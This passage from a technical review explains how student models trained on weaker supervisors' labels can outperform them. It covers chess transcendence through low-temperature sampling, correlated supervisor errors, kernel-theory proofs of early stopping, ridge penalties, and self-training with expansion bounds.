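They managed this only when the researchers changed how the models chose their moves. A model assigns a probability to each move, and ordinarily it picks at random according to those probabilities. Sampling at a temperature $\tau$ replaces each probability $p(y)$ with

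$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the move probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour the most likely move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide equally among six worse ones, with 10% choosing each. Because the best move is more common than any single worse one, a perfect imitator plays it more often as the temperature falls: 40% of the time at 1, 73% at 0.5, and practically always at 0.001, the lowest setting that Zhang and colleagues used.

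Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in an idealised version of the problem. If several players contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 scores the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the imitator can outperform a single player whose mistakes are random, because at low temperature it picks the move that player made most often.

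The gains came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose the best move 30% of the time instead of 23%. This would be expected if weaker players mostly play sensibly but blunder in different places.

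Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on games up to 1500 failed to improve because stronger players differ less from one another. They say a player rated 1000 is like a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy player rated 2000. In positions common enough to measure, the games up to 1500 did contain less varied moves than the other two sets. The explanation is plausible, but three models are a small sample to test it on.

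Chess ratings also need some caution. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) examined how papers on chess language models estimate strength and found that no two used the same tournament setting, so their ratings are not comparable with one another or with those on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by calibrating their computer opponent on Lichess, against bots that imitate human players. The weakest model's gain of nearly 500 points is probably too large to be an artefact of the rating scale, but the middle model's gain of about 200 is less certain.

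These models had never seen stronger play, so they had no latent knowledge of it for the games to elicit. They did need some sense of which positions are alike, because almost every game is unique after about 15 moves, which leaves no other players' moves in the same position to average. They learned this from the same flawed games.

The OpenAI chess results may differ because Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's most likely move as the label, and choosing that move had already averaged out the supervisor's random variation. The remaining mistakes were consistent, and with the smallest supervisors the student recovered almost none of the gap.

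### Three ways to outperform a group

Voting works only if the members of a group make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call averaging out such mistakes "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform everyone who contributed to its data. They tested all three with invented facts about fictional people and places, supplied by simulated supervisors that each had only some of the facts. The students were pretrained language models, but their pretraining data could not have included these facts.

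**Denoising.** Each supervisor knew a random fraction of the facts and had an independent false belief about each of the rest. With 100 supervisors who were each right 20% of the time, the student answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 supervisors would agree on the true answer while the other 80 were spread over many false ones, so the true answer was usually the most common. As in chess, the advantage depended on low temperature, and at a temperature of 1 the student's accuracy stayed close to the supervisors' own.

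**Selection.** If most people share a misconception, a vote endorses it. A student can still learn the truth if people write more about what they know. Suppose 95 people hold the same false belief about a point of law and write one post each, while five lawyers write 20 posts each. The true answer then appears 100 times and the false one 95 times. For two supervisors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues derive the condition

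$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r$ is how well each supervisor answers question $x$, and $g$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the data came from that supervisor. On average, supervisors who answer a question better must also supply more of the answers to it. Students approached perfect accuracy in this setting even when each supervisor knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough supervisors and they mostly answered questions in their own specialities.

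**Generalization.** The student may also combine facts that no single supervisor knew together. If one supervisor knows who employs Ada and another knows where that employer is based, the student might work out where Ada's employer is based. This was much harder. After 80,000 worked examples of such combinations, the student got 34% of new ones right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Writing out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%, but each step was then a fact that some supervisor knew, so the task had become selection.

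Only denoising is averaging in the sense of Condorcet's formula. Selection also counts answers, but it depends on who chose to answer, and a supervisor who labels every question doesn't provide that information. In generalization, the right answer isn't in the data. Abreu and colleagues attribute the student's success there to a bias towards simple solutions, since combining facts is simpler than memorising every combination.

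### Errors that people share

The main objection to the averaging account is that real supervisors' errors aren't random, because people misjudge the same hard cases for the same reasons. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured this by paying three workers to label each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%.

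If the workers' errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, taking a majority vote among the three workers would have lowered the error rate to about 6%. All three would have chosen the same wrong label on only three or four photographs. Going by Wei and colleagues' figures, they did so on about 240. On a version with 100 classes, the most common label for pictures of shrews, streetcars and pine trees was a wrong one. For such pictures, adding more workers of the same kind would only make the vote more likely to produce the wrong label.

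The overlap between people's errors varies by task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measures it for ten observers on a test of visual grouping, using a score that is 0 when two people's errors coincide only by chance and 1 when they coincide completely. Pairs of observers averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the correlation between two human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

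AI supervisors may share more of their errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies. When errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging any number of forecasts reduces the variance of the error no more than averaging $1/\rho$ independent forecasts would. This limit is between three and ten independent forecasts for people, but only 1.3 for these models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84% while the best single model scored 91%, because the models that failed on a question usually picked the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so better supervisors won't necessarily solve the problem.

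Even a minority of voters can decide a vote if their opinions have a common source. Orzechowski and colleagues describe a model in which a share $p$ of voters judge independently and are right with probability $r$, while the rest all repeat one opinion. A large group is reliably right only if $pr > 1/2$. With $r = 0.7$, at least 72% of the voters have to be independent. If only 60% are, their correct votes make up just 42% of the total, so the shared opinion decides every vote. If that opinion is right 60% of the time, so is the group, while each independent voter is right 70% of the time.

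Averaging still removes the random part of the error. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, with 10 points of random error and 20 points of error that follow a learnable pattern, a student with enough data could reach 80%. With a ceiling of 100%, its PGR would be 0.33.

The same division appears in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), in which a student model learned to describe the playing style in a chess game from about three million sets of descriptions by a larger model. The student's claims about a game were closer to the larger model's typical claims than the larger model's own second attempt was, because always choosing the most likely wording removed the random variation. But 4.5% of its descriptions contradicted what had happened on the board, about the same rate as the larger model's. The rate fell to 0.5% only after Badanin retrained the student on the sets without detected contradictions.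 The large amount of data didn't remove the larger model's recurring errors, though this isn't weak-to-strong generalization, because the student was the smaller model.

Which errors count as random also depends on the student. One model may detect a pattern that another can't. If better students also predict human mistakes better, which is the worry about human simulators, averaging will remove fewer errors as students improve. Even at its best, averaging yields only the answer that supervisors would most often give to similar questions. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit for their chess models, and say that denoising is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

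## Early stopping in students with no pretraining: what kernel theory proves

Averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on the input in a consistent way, because a student with enough labels can learn the pattern. But a student may learn the supervisor's errors more slowly than it learns the truth. If training stops after it learns the truth but before it learns the errors, the student can outperform the supervisor without any pretraining. Medvedev and colleagues prove this for networks simple enough to analyse exactly. Their supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, and their student gets unlimited labels, so the gain can't come from averaging out random mistakes.

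### Random features and kernels

The networks have two layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own random weights $u_i$, adds up the results and applies an activation function $\sigma$. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer forms a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(u_i \cdot x)$$

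Training changes only the weights $w_i$. The first layer keeps its random values, so the network can only learn weighted sums of random features.

The supervisor has $M$ units and trains on unlimited true labels until it has the best weights those units allow, so all its errors come from having too few units. The student has many more units (infinitely many in the proofs) and trains on the supervisor's outputs. It starts with every $w_i$ at zero, so it initially answers zero to every question. The answers are numbers rather than "yes" or "no", and the error is the average squared difference from the truth, scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

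When training raises the student's output on one input, it also changes the output on others. The size of the change depends on how similarly the random units respond to the two inputs, which the kernel measures:

$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(u\cdot x)\,\sigma(u\cdot x')\big]$$

The average is over all the random weights a unit could have. If units that respond strongly to $x$ also tend to respond strongly to $x'$, the kernel is large, and what the student learns about $x$ carries over to $x'$. In the last section, a student's bias determined which questions it grouped together. Here the kernel determines how closely inputs are related, by degrees instead of in separate groups. For an infinitely wide student, the kernel determines the whole course of training, so two networks with different features but the same kernel would compute the same function at every moment of training.

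### What the student learns first

Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions. Averaging the kernel against an eigenfunction $e_k$ gives back the same function, multiplied by a constant $\psi_k$, its eigenvalue:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,e_k(x')\big] = \psi_k\,e_k(x)$$

Any function the student can learn is a sum of eigenfunctions, each multiplied by a coefficient, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The average product of any two different eigenfunctions is zero, and the average square of each is 1. The average square of a function, called its energy, is therefore the sum of its squared coefficients, so we can calculate an error one component at a time.

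Suppose the supervisor's function has the coefficient $s_k$ on $e_k$, and the student's has $a_k(t)$ after training for a time $t$, which is the number of steps multiplied by their size. With very small steps, the student closes the gap at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue:

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = \psi_k\,(s_k - a_k)$$

Since the student starts at zero, the solution is

$$a_k(t) = \left(1-e^{-\psi_k t}\right)s_k$$

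The student has learned 63% of the supervisor's coefficient at $t = 1/\psi_k$ and 95% at $t = 3/\psi_k$. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn as one with an eigenvalue of 1. Early stopping acts as a filter because the student has learned most of the fast components but little of the slow ones when training ends.

The architecture and the distribution of inputs determine which components the student learns quickly. For ReLU units and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. Medvedev and colleagues show that the eigenvalue for degree $k$ is on the order of $1/d^{k+1}$. With 100 dimensions, a quadratic component takes on the order of 100 times as long to learn as a linear one, and a component of degree four takes on the order of 10,000 times as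 long as the quadratic one. Odd degrees above one have an eigenvalue of zero, so the student never learns them. The student has this generic bias towards simple functions without having learned it from data.

### A worked example

Let the truth be a single component, $e_1$, with an eigenvalue of 1. The supervisor has a coefficient of 0.95 on $e_1$. It also has stray energy of 0.0475 on components with an eigenvalue of 0.01, where the truth has none. Its error is

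$$(1-0.95)^2 + 0.0475 = 0.05$$

By $t=8$ the student has learned over 99.9% of the supervisor's coefficient on $e_1$, but only 7.7% of each stray coefficient. Energy goes with the square, so it has 0.6% of the stray energy, and its error is

$$(1-0.9497)^2 + 0.0059 \times 0.0475 \approx 0.0028$$

That is about an eighteenth of the supervisor's error. If training continues, the student slowly learns the stray components too, and its error rises back to 0.05.

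The last column of the table shows the result with the eigenvalues swapped, so that the truth has eigenvalue 0.01 and the stray components have eigenvalue 1.

| Training time | Student's error | Student's squared difference from the supervisor | Student's error with eigenvalues swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.0028 | 0.040 | 0.907 |
| 30 | 0.0057 | 0.026 | 0.616 |
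| 100 | 0.021 | 0.0064 | 0.207 |
| 300 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.057 |
| Endless | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the target is slow to learn, the student copies nearly all the supervisor's stray components before it has learned much of the truth, so its error never falls below the supervisor's. The gain also vanishes if the truth and the stray components have the same eigenvalue, because the student is then a scaled-down copy of the supervisor, and scaling down a supervisor that already fits as well as possible increases its error. So the student needs a kernel that suits the task, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch argument.

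### Why a narrow supervisor's errors are slow to learn

Each of the supervisor's random units responds to a mixture of all the components. The supervisor chooses its weights so that the parts of these mixtures that match the truth add up, but it has too few units to cancel the other parts across thousands of components. The remainder is spread over the many components that the student learns slowly. The student has so many units that their individual peculiarities average out, so it learns along the eigenfunctions themselves instead of the supervisor's mixtures.

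The numbers in the worked example follow because the supervisor is a best fit. If its error is $L$ and the truth is one component, its coefficient on the truth is $1-L$ and its stray energy is $L(1-L)$. The shortfall on the truth contributes $L^2$ to the error. Early stopping can remove the stray energy but not the shortfall, so it can reduce the error from $L$ to roughly $L^2$, which in the example is from 0.05 to about 0.0025.

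Medvedev and colleagues prove one theorem for ReLU networks and another for linear ones. For ReLU networks, they assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the true function is a polynomial with only even degrees, up to some degree $k$, plus perhaps a linear function. The supervisor's number of units, $M$, must be at least on the order of $d^{2k}$. If the student stops training at the right time, the ratio of its error to the supervisor's shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the PGR approaches 1 as $M$ grows.

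They also show that, with more than 200 dimensions, the student's error is at most of order $L^{1.49}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of 0.001. This result depends on Gaussian universality, the assumption that the errors would be the same if the eigenfunctions' values were normally distributed. Experiments support the assumption in several settings, but no one has proved it for these networks.

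For a quadratic target in 200 dimensions, the required width, $d^{2k}$, is 1.6 billion units. But the effect appeared in simulations with much smaller networks. With 32 inputs and a linear target, a student with 16,384 units clearly outperformed supervisors with 16 to 256 units when its training stopped at the right time. With further training, the student lost this advantage and ended with the same error as its supervisor.

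The theorem for linear networks doesn't need the universality assumption. If $\sigma$ returns its input unchanged, the eigenfunctions are the input coordinates and the eigenvalues are their variances. Medvedev and colleagues give $k$ coordinates a variance of 1 and all the others a much smaller one, and let the truth depend only on the first $k$. For a supervisor of suitable width, the student's error is at most of the order of $kL^2$, again apart from logarithmic factors, with probability at least 99%. In a variant of the theorem where the supervisor's error stays constant as the problem grows, the student's error is at most $100L^2$, which guarantees a gain only if $L$ is below 0.01.

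### A floor under the student's error

Squaring the error is about the best that this kind of student can do. Medvedev and colleagues prove that

$$L_{\text{student}} \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac{3}{4}L^2$$

The proof is geometric. Suppose a student starts at zero and moves towards its supervisor by gradient descent on the squared difference. No matter when it stops, scaling down its outputs would not bring them closer to the supervisor's labels. This confines the student's function to a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor's function. For the same reason, the supervisor's function lies in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the truth. The floor on the student's error is the squared distance from the truth to the nearest point the student could occupy.

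| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.0092 |
| 0.05 | 0.0024 |

In the worked example the student's error was 0.0028, which leaves little room for improvement. But a supervisor that is only slightly better than answering zero can't produce an accurate student. Adding more students doesn't help much, since even a chain of them, each trained on the previous one, can't get the error below $\frac{1}{4}L^2$.

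The proof doesn't use the student's features, so the floor holds for pretrained features as well as random ones. Good features can help a student reach the floor but not go below it. The floor does depend on where the student starts. If its top layer also begins with pretrained weights, and these already do the task better than the supervisor, the student only has to avoid unlearning what it has, and no floor applies.

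Medvedev and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of inductive bias. One favours certain directions away from zero, and they call it generic even if it comes from pretrained features. The other favours a particular function. In the example of the name Xu, knowing the sounds of Mandarin is like having good features, while having known people called Xu is like having a good starting point. On this account, a pretrained representation and an untrained network's preference for simple functions are both generic biases, while stored answers are a bias towards a particular function.

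The floor doesn't apply to a fine-tuned language model, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. It would apply to a linear probe that starts from zero and is trained with squared loss on plenty of weak labels.

### Targets that are partly slow

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues proved an exponent of 1.49, short of the best possible exponent of 2. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) closes this gap for pure targets, which consist of a single spherical harmonic. Its results also depend on Gaussian universality and an infinitely wide student, but its formulas agree closely with simulations in up to 28 dimensions.

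The formulas give both models' errors at any stopping time. They divide the student's error into a bias, which falls during training as the student learns more of the true function, and a variance, which rises as it fits errors that come from the supervisor's random units. The best time to stop is roughly when the two are equal. The formulas also imply that the supervisor in the worked example, with an error of 0.05, would be only about 160 units wide in a linear network with one input of variance 1 and 1,000 inputs of variance 0.01.

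To learn a target of degree $k_0$ in $d$ dimensions, the supervisor needs more than about $d^{k_0}$ units. If it has $d^\alpha$ units, with $\alpha$ greater than $k_0$, its error is of the order of $1/d^{\alpha-k_0}$, and a well-timed student's error is of the order of that number squared. Bad timing doesn't necessarily ruin the result. Take a target of degree two and a supervisor with $d^5$ units:

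- If the student stops once it has learned the components of degree two, its error is of the order of $L^2$.
- If it goes on to degree four, which takes about $d^2$ times as long, its error is of the order of $L^{5/3}$.
- If it goes on to degree six, it has also copied the components where most of the supervisor's errors lie, and its error is of the same order as the supervisor's.

When a target mixes parts of different degrees, any stopping time can be a compromise. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the supervisor again has $d^5$ units and the target is almost entirely of degree two, with a tiny part of degree four. A student that stops early misses the degree-four part, while one that trains long enough to learn it also copies the supervisor's degree-four errors. The student's error is therefore of the order of $L^{5/3}$ at best, where $L$ is the supervisor's error, even though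 each part alone would have allowed $L^2$. The loss is modest. Ignoring constants, with $d=10$ the supervisor's error would be 0.001 and the student's 0.00001, instead of the 0.000001 that squaring would give. Oliveira and Paquette prove that a student gains substantially on any mixture if the supervisor is wide enough to learn every part of it and the student stops within a certain window.

The student has a more serious problem if the supervisor is too narrow to learn part of the truth. In Oliveira and Paquette's example, the supervisor has only $d^3$ units, so it can learn degree two but almost nothing of degree four. The degree-four part's energy and the supervisor's error are both of order $1/d$. Early stopping removes the errors on degree two but leaves the degree-four part missing, so the student can improve on its supervisor by at most a constant factor. The filter makes each of the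 student's coefficients a fraction of the supervisor's, so a student of any width can't recover a component that the supervisor almost entirely lacks.

### Accuracy can rise where squared error barely falls

The floor applies to squared error, but most weak-to-strong experiments measure accuracy on questions with discrete answers, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" when the true function is positive, and a student has learned a function that is one tenth of the true one. Its squared error is 0.81, but all its answers are right because shrinking a function doesn't change its sign.

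The kernel model can produce nearly this result. With the eigenvalues of the worked example, a best-fitting supervisor with a squared error of 0.9 has a coefficient of 0.1 on the truth and a stray energy of 0.09. If the outputs are normally distributed, the supervisor's sign is right about 60% of the time. A student that stops at $t=8$ has a squared error of 0.81, well above the floor of 0.65, but its sign is right about 93% of the time. The floor on squared error therefore doesn't rule out an accurate classifier trained by a supervisor that is barely better than chance.

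Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a more extreme result for a setting where the correct answer depends on one hidden direction among a very large number of features. The supervisor trains on $n$ correct labels, and the student trains on a larger number of the supervisor's yes-or-no answers. As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy can approach 50% while the student's approaches 100%, even though the student could represent the supervisor exactly.

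Neither model stops early. Each has many more features than labels, so many sets of weights fit all its labels, and it ends with the smallest such set. Gradient descent from zero leads to the same solution. To find the student's accuracy, Wu and Sahai split its output into a part that follows the true direction, which they call survival, and the rest, which they call contamination. With $\lambda$ as the ratio of survival to contamination,

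$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\lambda$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. Accuracy depends only on the ratio, so the student can be accurate even if very little of the truth survives, as long as the contamination is even smaller.

Contamination stays low because the student's features have a few directions of high variance, and the true direction is among them. A small weight on such a direction has a large effect on the output, so fitting with small weights favours it. The weak labels contain a faint trace of the truth, which adds up as their number grows. The student also fits all of the supervisor's mistakes, but through a huge number of low-variance features that hardly affect its answers to new questions. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

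This success depends on the student's features as well as the fitting rule. The supervisor uses the same rule, but its features emphasise the true direction less, a difference Wu and Sahai interpret as the result of the student's better pretraining. When they give both models the same features, a student can no longer succeed with a supervisor that is close to guessing. They also expect the student to imitate its supervisor once weak labels greatly outnumber features. They doubt that the jump from guessing to near-perfect performance would be as sharp in practice, because the true direction in a real task rarely coincides with one of the model's main directions.

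### Other ways to hold the student back

Developers can also restrain a student with a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With unlimited labels, the student then learns the fraction $\psi_k/(\psi_k+\lambda)$ of each component. Like early stopping, the penalty favours fast components, but its cutoff is less sharp. In the worked example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.03 and gives an error of 0.009, compared with 0.0028 for early stopping.

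*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Moniri and Hassani, studies ridge penalties on both models when data are limited and the supervisor's own labels are noisy. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so there are no fast or slow components. The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance multiplied by the ratio of features to labels. With 500 features, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, no penalty on the student lets it beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is lower, a student with more weak labels than features can beat the supervisor by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer weak labels than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

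In that setting the student only makes up for bad tuning that whoever trained the supervisor could have fixed. Moniri and Hassani then let the student penalise one direction less than the rest, as if pretraining had marked it as important. If that direction is close enough to the truth, and not just weakly related to it, the student outperforms even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. So when the models have equal capacity and there are no differences in speed to exploit, Moniri and Hassani's student can outperform its supervisor only if the supervisor is poorly tuned or the student has prior information about the task.

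Limiting the number of weak labels can replace both penalties and early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student and the supervisor the same features and the same training rule, and train both to a perfect fit. The student still outperforms the supervisor if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range, or in some cases within either of two separate ranges. With $m$ labels, the student's weights can vary in only $m$ directions, which may not be enough to reproduce the supervisor. The student needs enough labels to learn the true function, but not so many that it also learns the supervisor's errors. If the student is wider than its supervisor, the smaller of its width and its number of labels limits what it can copy. This mechanism still depends on some directions having more variance than others, so it too relies on a match between the inputs and the task.

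### Finding the moment to stop

The stopping times in these proofs depend on information that nobody would have in practice. The same is true of *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026), which proves that early stopping achieves essentially the best possible error rate on a standard problem, separating two overlapping clusters, and can need far fewer examples than training to a perfect fit. Its stopping time depends on the true distribution of the data. The paper presents it as evidence that a good time exists and does not offer it as a rule for finding one.

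Weak labels are little help in finding the best stopping time. In the worked example, the student's difference from its supervisor falls throughout training, with no distinctive change when the student is most accurate. The difference falls quickly until about $t=4$ and slowly after that, so an experimenter might guess that the fast components have been learned by then. If the components had many different eigenvalues, the curve would have no such bend.

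Burns and colleagues ran into this problem with language models. On the language tasks, performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.10 lower when they chose the stopping point by weak labels than when they used true labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore gained only part of the 0.15 that early stopping could add.

In students much larger than their supervisors, accuracy rose early and then fell, as a kernel theorist would expect. These students were still on their first pass through the data, so they can't simply have been memorising individual labels and must have been learning the supervisor's errors as a pattern. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for a convolutional student that learns its own features from a linear supervisor. With plentiful data, the student's accuracy peaked early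 and then often fell to the supervisor's level or below, but with limited data the student could outperform the supervisor without stopping early.

But early stopping probably isn't the whole explanation for language models. Burns and colleagues' students usually beat their supervisors at the end of training too, and stopping at the best point only increased the gain. A few passes through a limited dataset may already amount to an early stop, since the theory predicts full imitation only after very long training on unlimited labels. One could test this by training a language-model student on fresh weak labels until its accuracy stops changing. If kernel filtering explains the gain, accuracy should eventually fall to the supervisor's level. If it levels off well above that, something other than slow learning must be keeping the student from copying the supervisor's errors.

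## Self-training: learning from the student's own predictions

If a student has to treat two similar inputs alike and the supervisor labelled only one of them correctly, the student can't match both labels, however long it trains. This can keep it from copying the error. Self-training, which means training a model on its own predictions or those of an earlier copy, relies on this effect. Researchers have used the method since at least the 1990s.

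### How self-training works

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on a small set of labelled examples.
2. Run it on a much larger set of unlabelled inputs and record its answers.
3. Train a fresh model on those answers, usually with a penalty for answering differently on slightly different versions of the same input, such as a photo and a cropped copy of it.
4. Relabel the inputs with the new model, and repeat if that helps.

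Steps 2 and 3 are a form of weak-to-strong training when the second model is stronger than the first. Much of the theory of self-training therefore applies to weak labels too.

Self-training adds no true labels after the first step, and by the data-processing inequality, processing the existing labels cannot add information about the truth. The student can still improve because a set of labels can contain more information than its accuracy suggests. If 80 out of 100 labels are right, the set as a whole may be enough to determine all 100 answers. The student also has to identify which inputs belong together, which it can do using the unlabelled inputs and its own inductive bias.

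Suppose the student must give the same label to all 100 inputs in a cluster. If the supervisor mislabels 20 of them, the correct label disagrees with 20 of the supervisor's labels and the wrong one disagrees with 80. Training favours the smaller disagreement, so the student makes no errors. If the supervisor mislabels 60, the wrong label disagrees with only 40, and the student gets all 100 inputs wrong.

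The result for a whole dataset depends on where the errors fall. In the table, a supervisor labels ten such clusters and gets 70% of the 1,000 inputs right each time.

| Where the supervisor's 300 errors fall | Student's errors | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in every cluster | 0 | 100% |
| 100 in each of three clusters | 300 | 70% |
| 60 in each of five clusters | 500 | 50% |

Averaging needs the supervisor's errors to be random, but here they can be systematic. A supervisor might mislabel every cat photographed in dim light. That rule is simple, but a student that has to treat dim and bright photos of cats alike can't copy it, and will correct the errors as long as most of the photos are bright.

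### Expansion

Real inputs rarely come in clusters with clear boundaries. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) use chains of neighbours instead. They choose a set of transformations that shouldn't change the answer, such as small changes to an image. Two inputs are neighbours if some transformation of one is very close to some transformation of the other.

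Let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class $i$ that a set of inputs $V$ makes up, and let $N(V)$ be all the neighbours of inputs in $V$. The class has expansion $c$ if

$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

for every set $V$ up to a certain size. With $c=4$, any 10% of the cat photos must have neighbours that make up at least 40% of the cat photos. No group of cats can then be cut off from the rest, so a group of mislabelled cats must have correctly labelled neighbours.

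Wei and colleagues also need the classes to be separate. Let $\mu$ be the share of inputs that some allowed transformation would move into another class, and let $\varepsilon$ be the supervisor's error rate. They prove that a student that minimises a suitable mixture of disagreement with the labels and inconsistency between transformed inputs satisfies

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\varepsilon + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

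The theorem requires $c > 3$ and the supervisor to mislabel less than a third of each class. With $c=5$, $\varepsilon=15\%$ and $\mu=1\%$, the student's error is at most 10%.

The proof concerns a student that always gives neighbours the same answer and, like the true rule, disagrees with a share $\varepsilon$ of the supervisor's labels. If the student repeated the supervisor's errors on more than $\varepsilon/(c-1)$ of the inputs, then by expansion those inputs would have more correctly labelled neighbours than there are repeated errors. The student would have to give those neighbours the same wrong answers, so it would disagree with more correct labels than the number of errors it repeats. Its total disagreement would then exceed $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption, so it can repeat errors on at most $\varepsilon/(c-1)$ of the inputs. The same argument limits its new errors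 to that share, which explains the factor of 2 in the bound.

The guarantee is weak for poor supervisors because $c$ can't exceed one divided by the supervisor's worst error rate on any class. If the classes are perfectly separate and the supervisor has the same error rate on each, the theorem guarantees only that a supervisor with 30% error produces a student with at most 26% error. The bound falls to 10% when the supervisor's error is 20%, and to about 2% when it is 10%.

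Wei and colleagues also prove a version that uses no labels. If every subset of up to half a class expands by a factor above 1, and the classes are separate enough, a student can recover the classes almost perfectly by answering consistently and using every class often enough. Labels are then needed only to name the classes.

Expansion holds for all inputs that could occur, but not for the training set, because any two training photos are usually too different to be neighbours. To check the assumption, Wei and colleagues searched the images that a generative network could produce. They found correctly classified neighbours for misclassified images, whereas the nearest of 100,000 sampled training images were much further away. The student therefore has to extend its consistency to inputs it never trains on, which depends on its inductive bias.

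### Correcting labels and filling in missing ones

Expansion can also explain ordinary weak-to-strong training, which has no penalty for inconsistency. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a supervisor that labels some inputs, with errors, and skips the rest. The paper distinguishes two effects. In "pseudolabel correction", the student is more accurate than its supervisor on the inputs the supervisor labelled. In "coverage expansion", it also does well on the inputs the supervisor skipped. Coverage here means the share of inputs with a weak label, not pretraining coverage. In the cluster of 100, if the supervisor labelled only ten inputs and got eight right, the student would still answer all 100 correctly.

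Their definition compares two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$. There is expansion $c$ between them if every sufficiently large subset $U$ of $B$ satisfies

$$P(N(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B)$$

For label correction, let $B$ be the correctly labelled inputs of one class and $A$ the wrongly labelled inputs of the same class. If the student answers 90% of $B$ correctly and $c$ is 0.8, the neighbours of those inputs make up more than 72% of $A$. A student that treats neighbours alike will answer that part of $A$ correctly, despite its wrong labels. Since $c$ now relates a share of $B$ to a share of $A$, it can't usefully exceed 1. The expansion condition only has to hold for subsets that some possible student would produce, so it depends on the student as well as the data.

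Let $D$ be the share of the class's labels that the student disagrees with, and $\rho$ the share of inputs on which it isn't consistent with its neighbours. For a student that fits the labels reasonably well, Lang and colleagues prove

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{D-\varepsilon(2c'-1)+2c'\varepsilon\rho}{1-2c'\varepsilon}, \qquad c'=\frac{c}{1-\varepsilon+c\,\varepsilon}$$

In the ideal case, with $c=1$ and $\rho=0$, this becomes

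$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{D-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a supervisor error of 20%, a student that disagrees with 23% of the labels is wrong on at most 5% of the inputs, and one that disagrees with exactly 20% makes no errors. The guarantee weakens quickly as $c$ falls. For the student that disagrees with 20% of the labels, the bound rises to 15% at $c=0.7$ and to 23% at $c=0.5$, which is higher than the supervisor's error.

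In the ideal case, the same formula covers the skipped inputs if they have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled inputs. The wrongly labelled neighbours matter because a student that answers the skipped inputs correctly must then also contradict a substantial fraction of the wrong labels, so its disagreement with the labels gives information about its errors.

The ideal case goes back to Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell's 1998 work on co-training, in which each input has two parts that are independent once the true answer is fixed. To classify a web page, for instance, the supervisor might use only the links that point to it and the student only the words on it. The student doesn't have access to whatever caused the supervisor's errors, so it can't learn to copy them.

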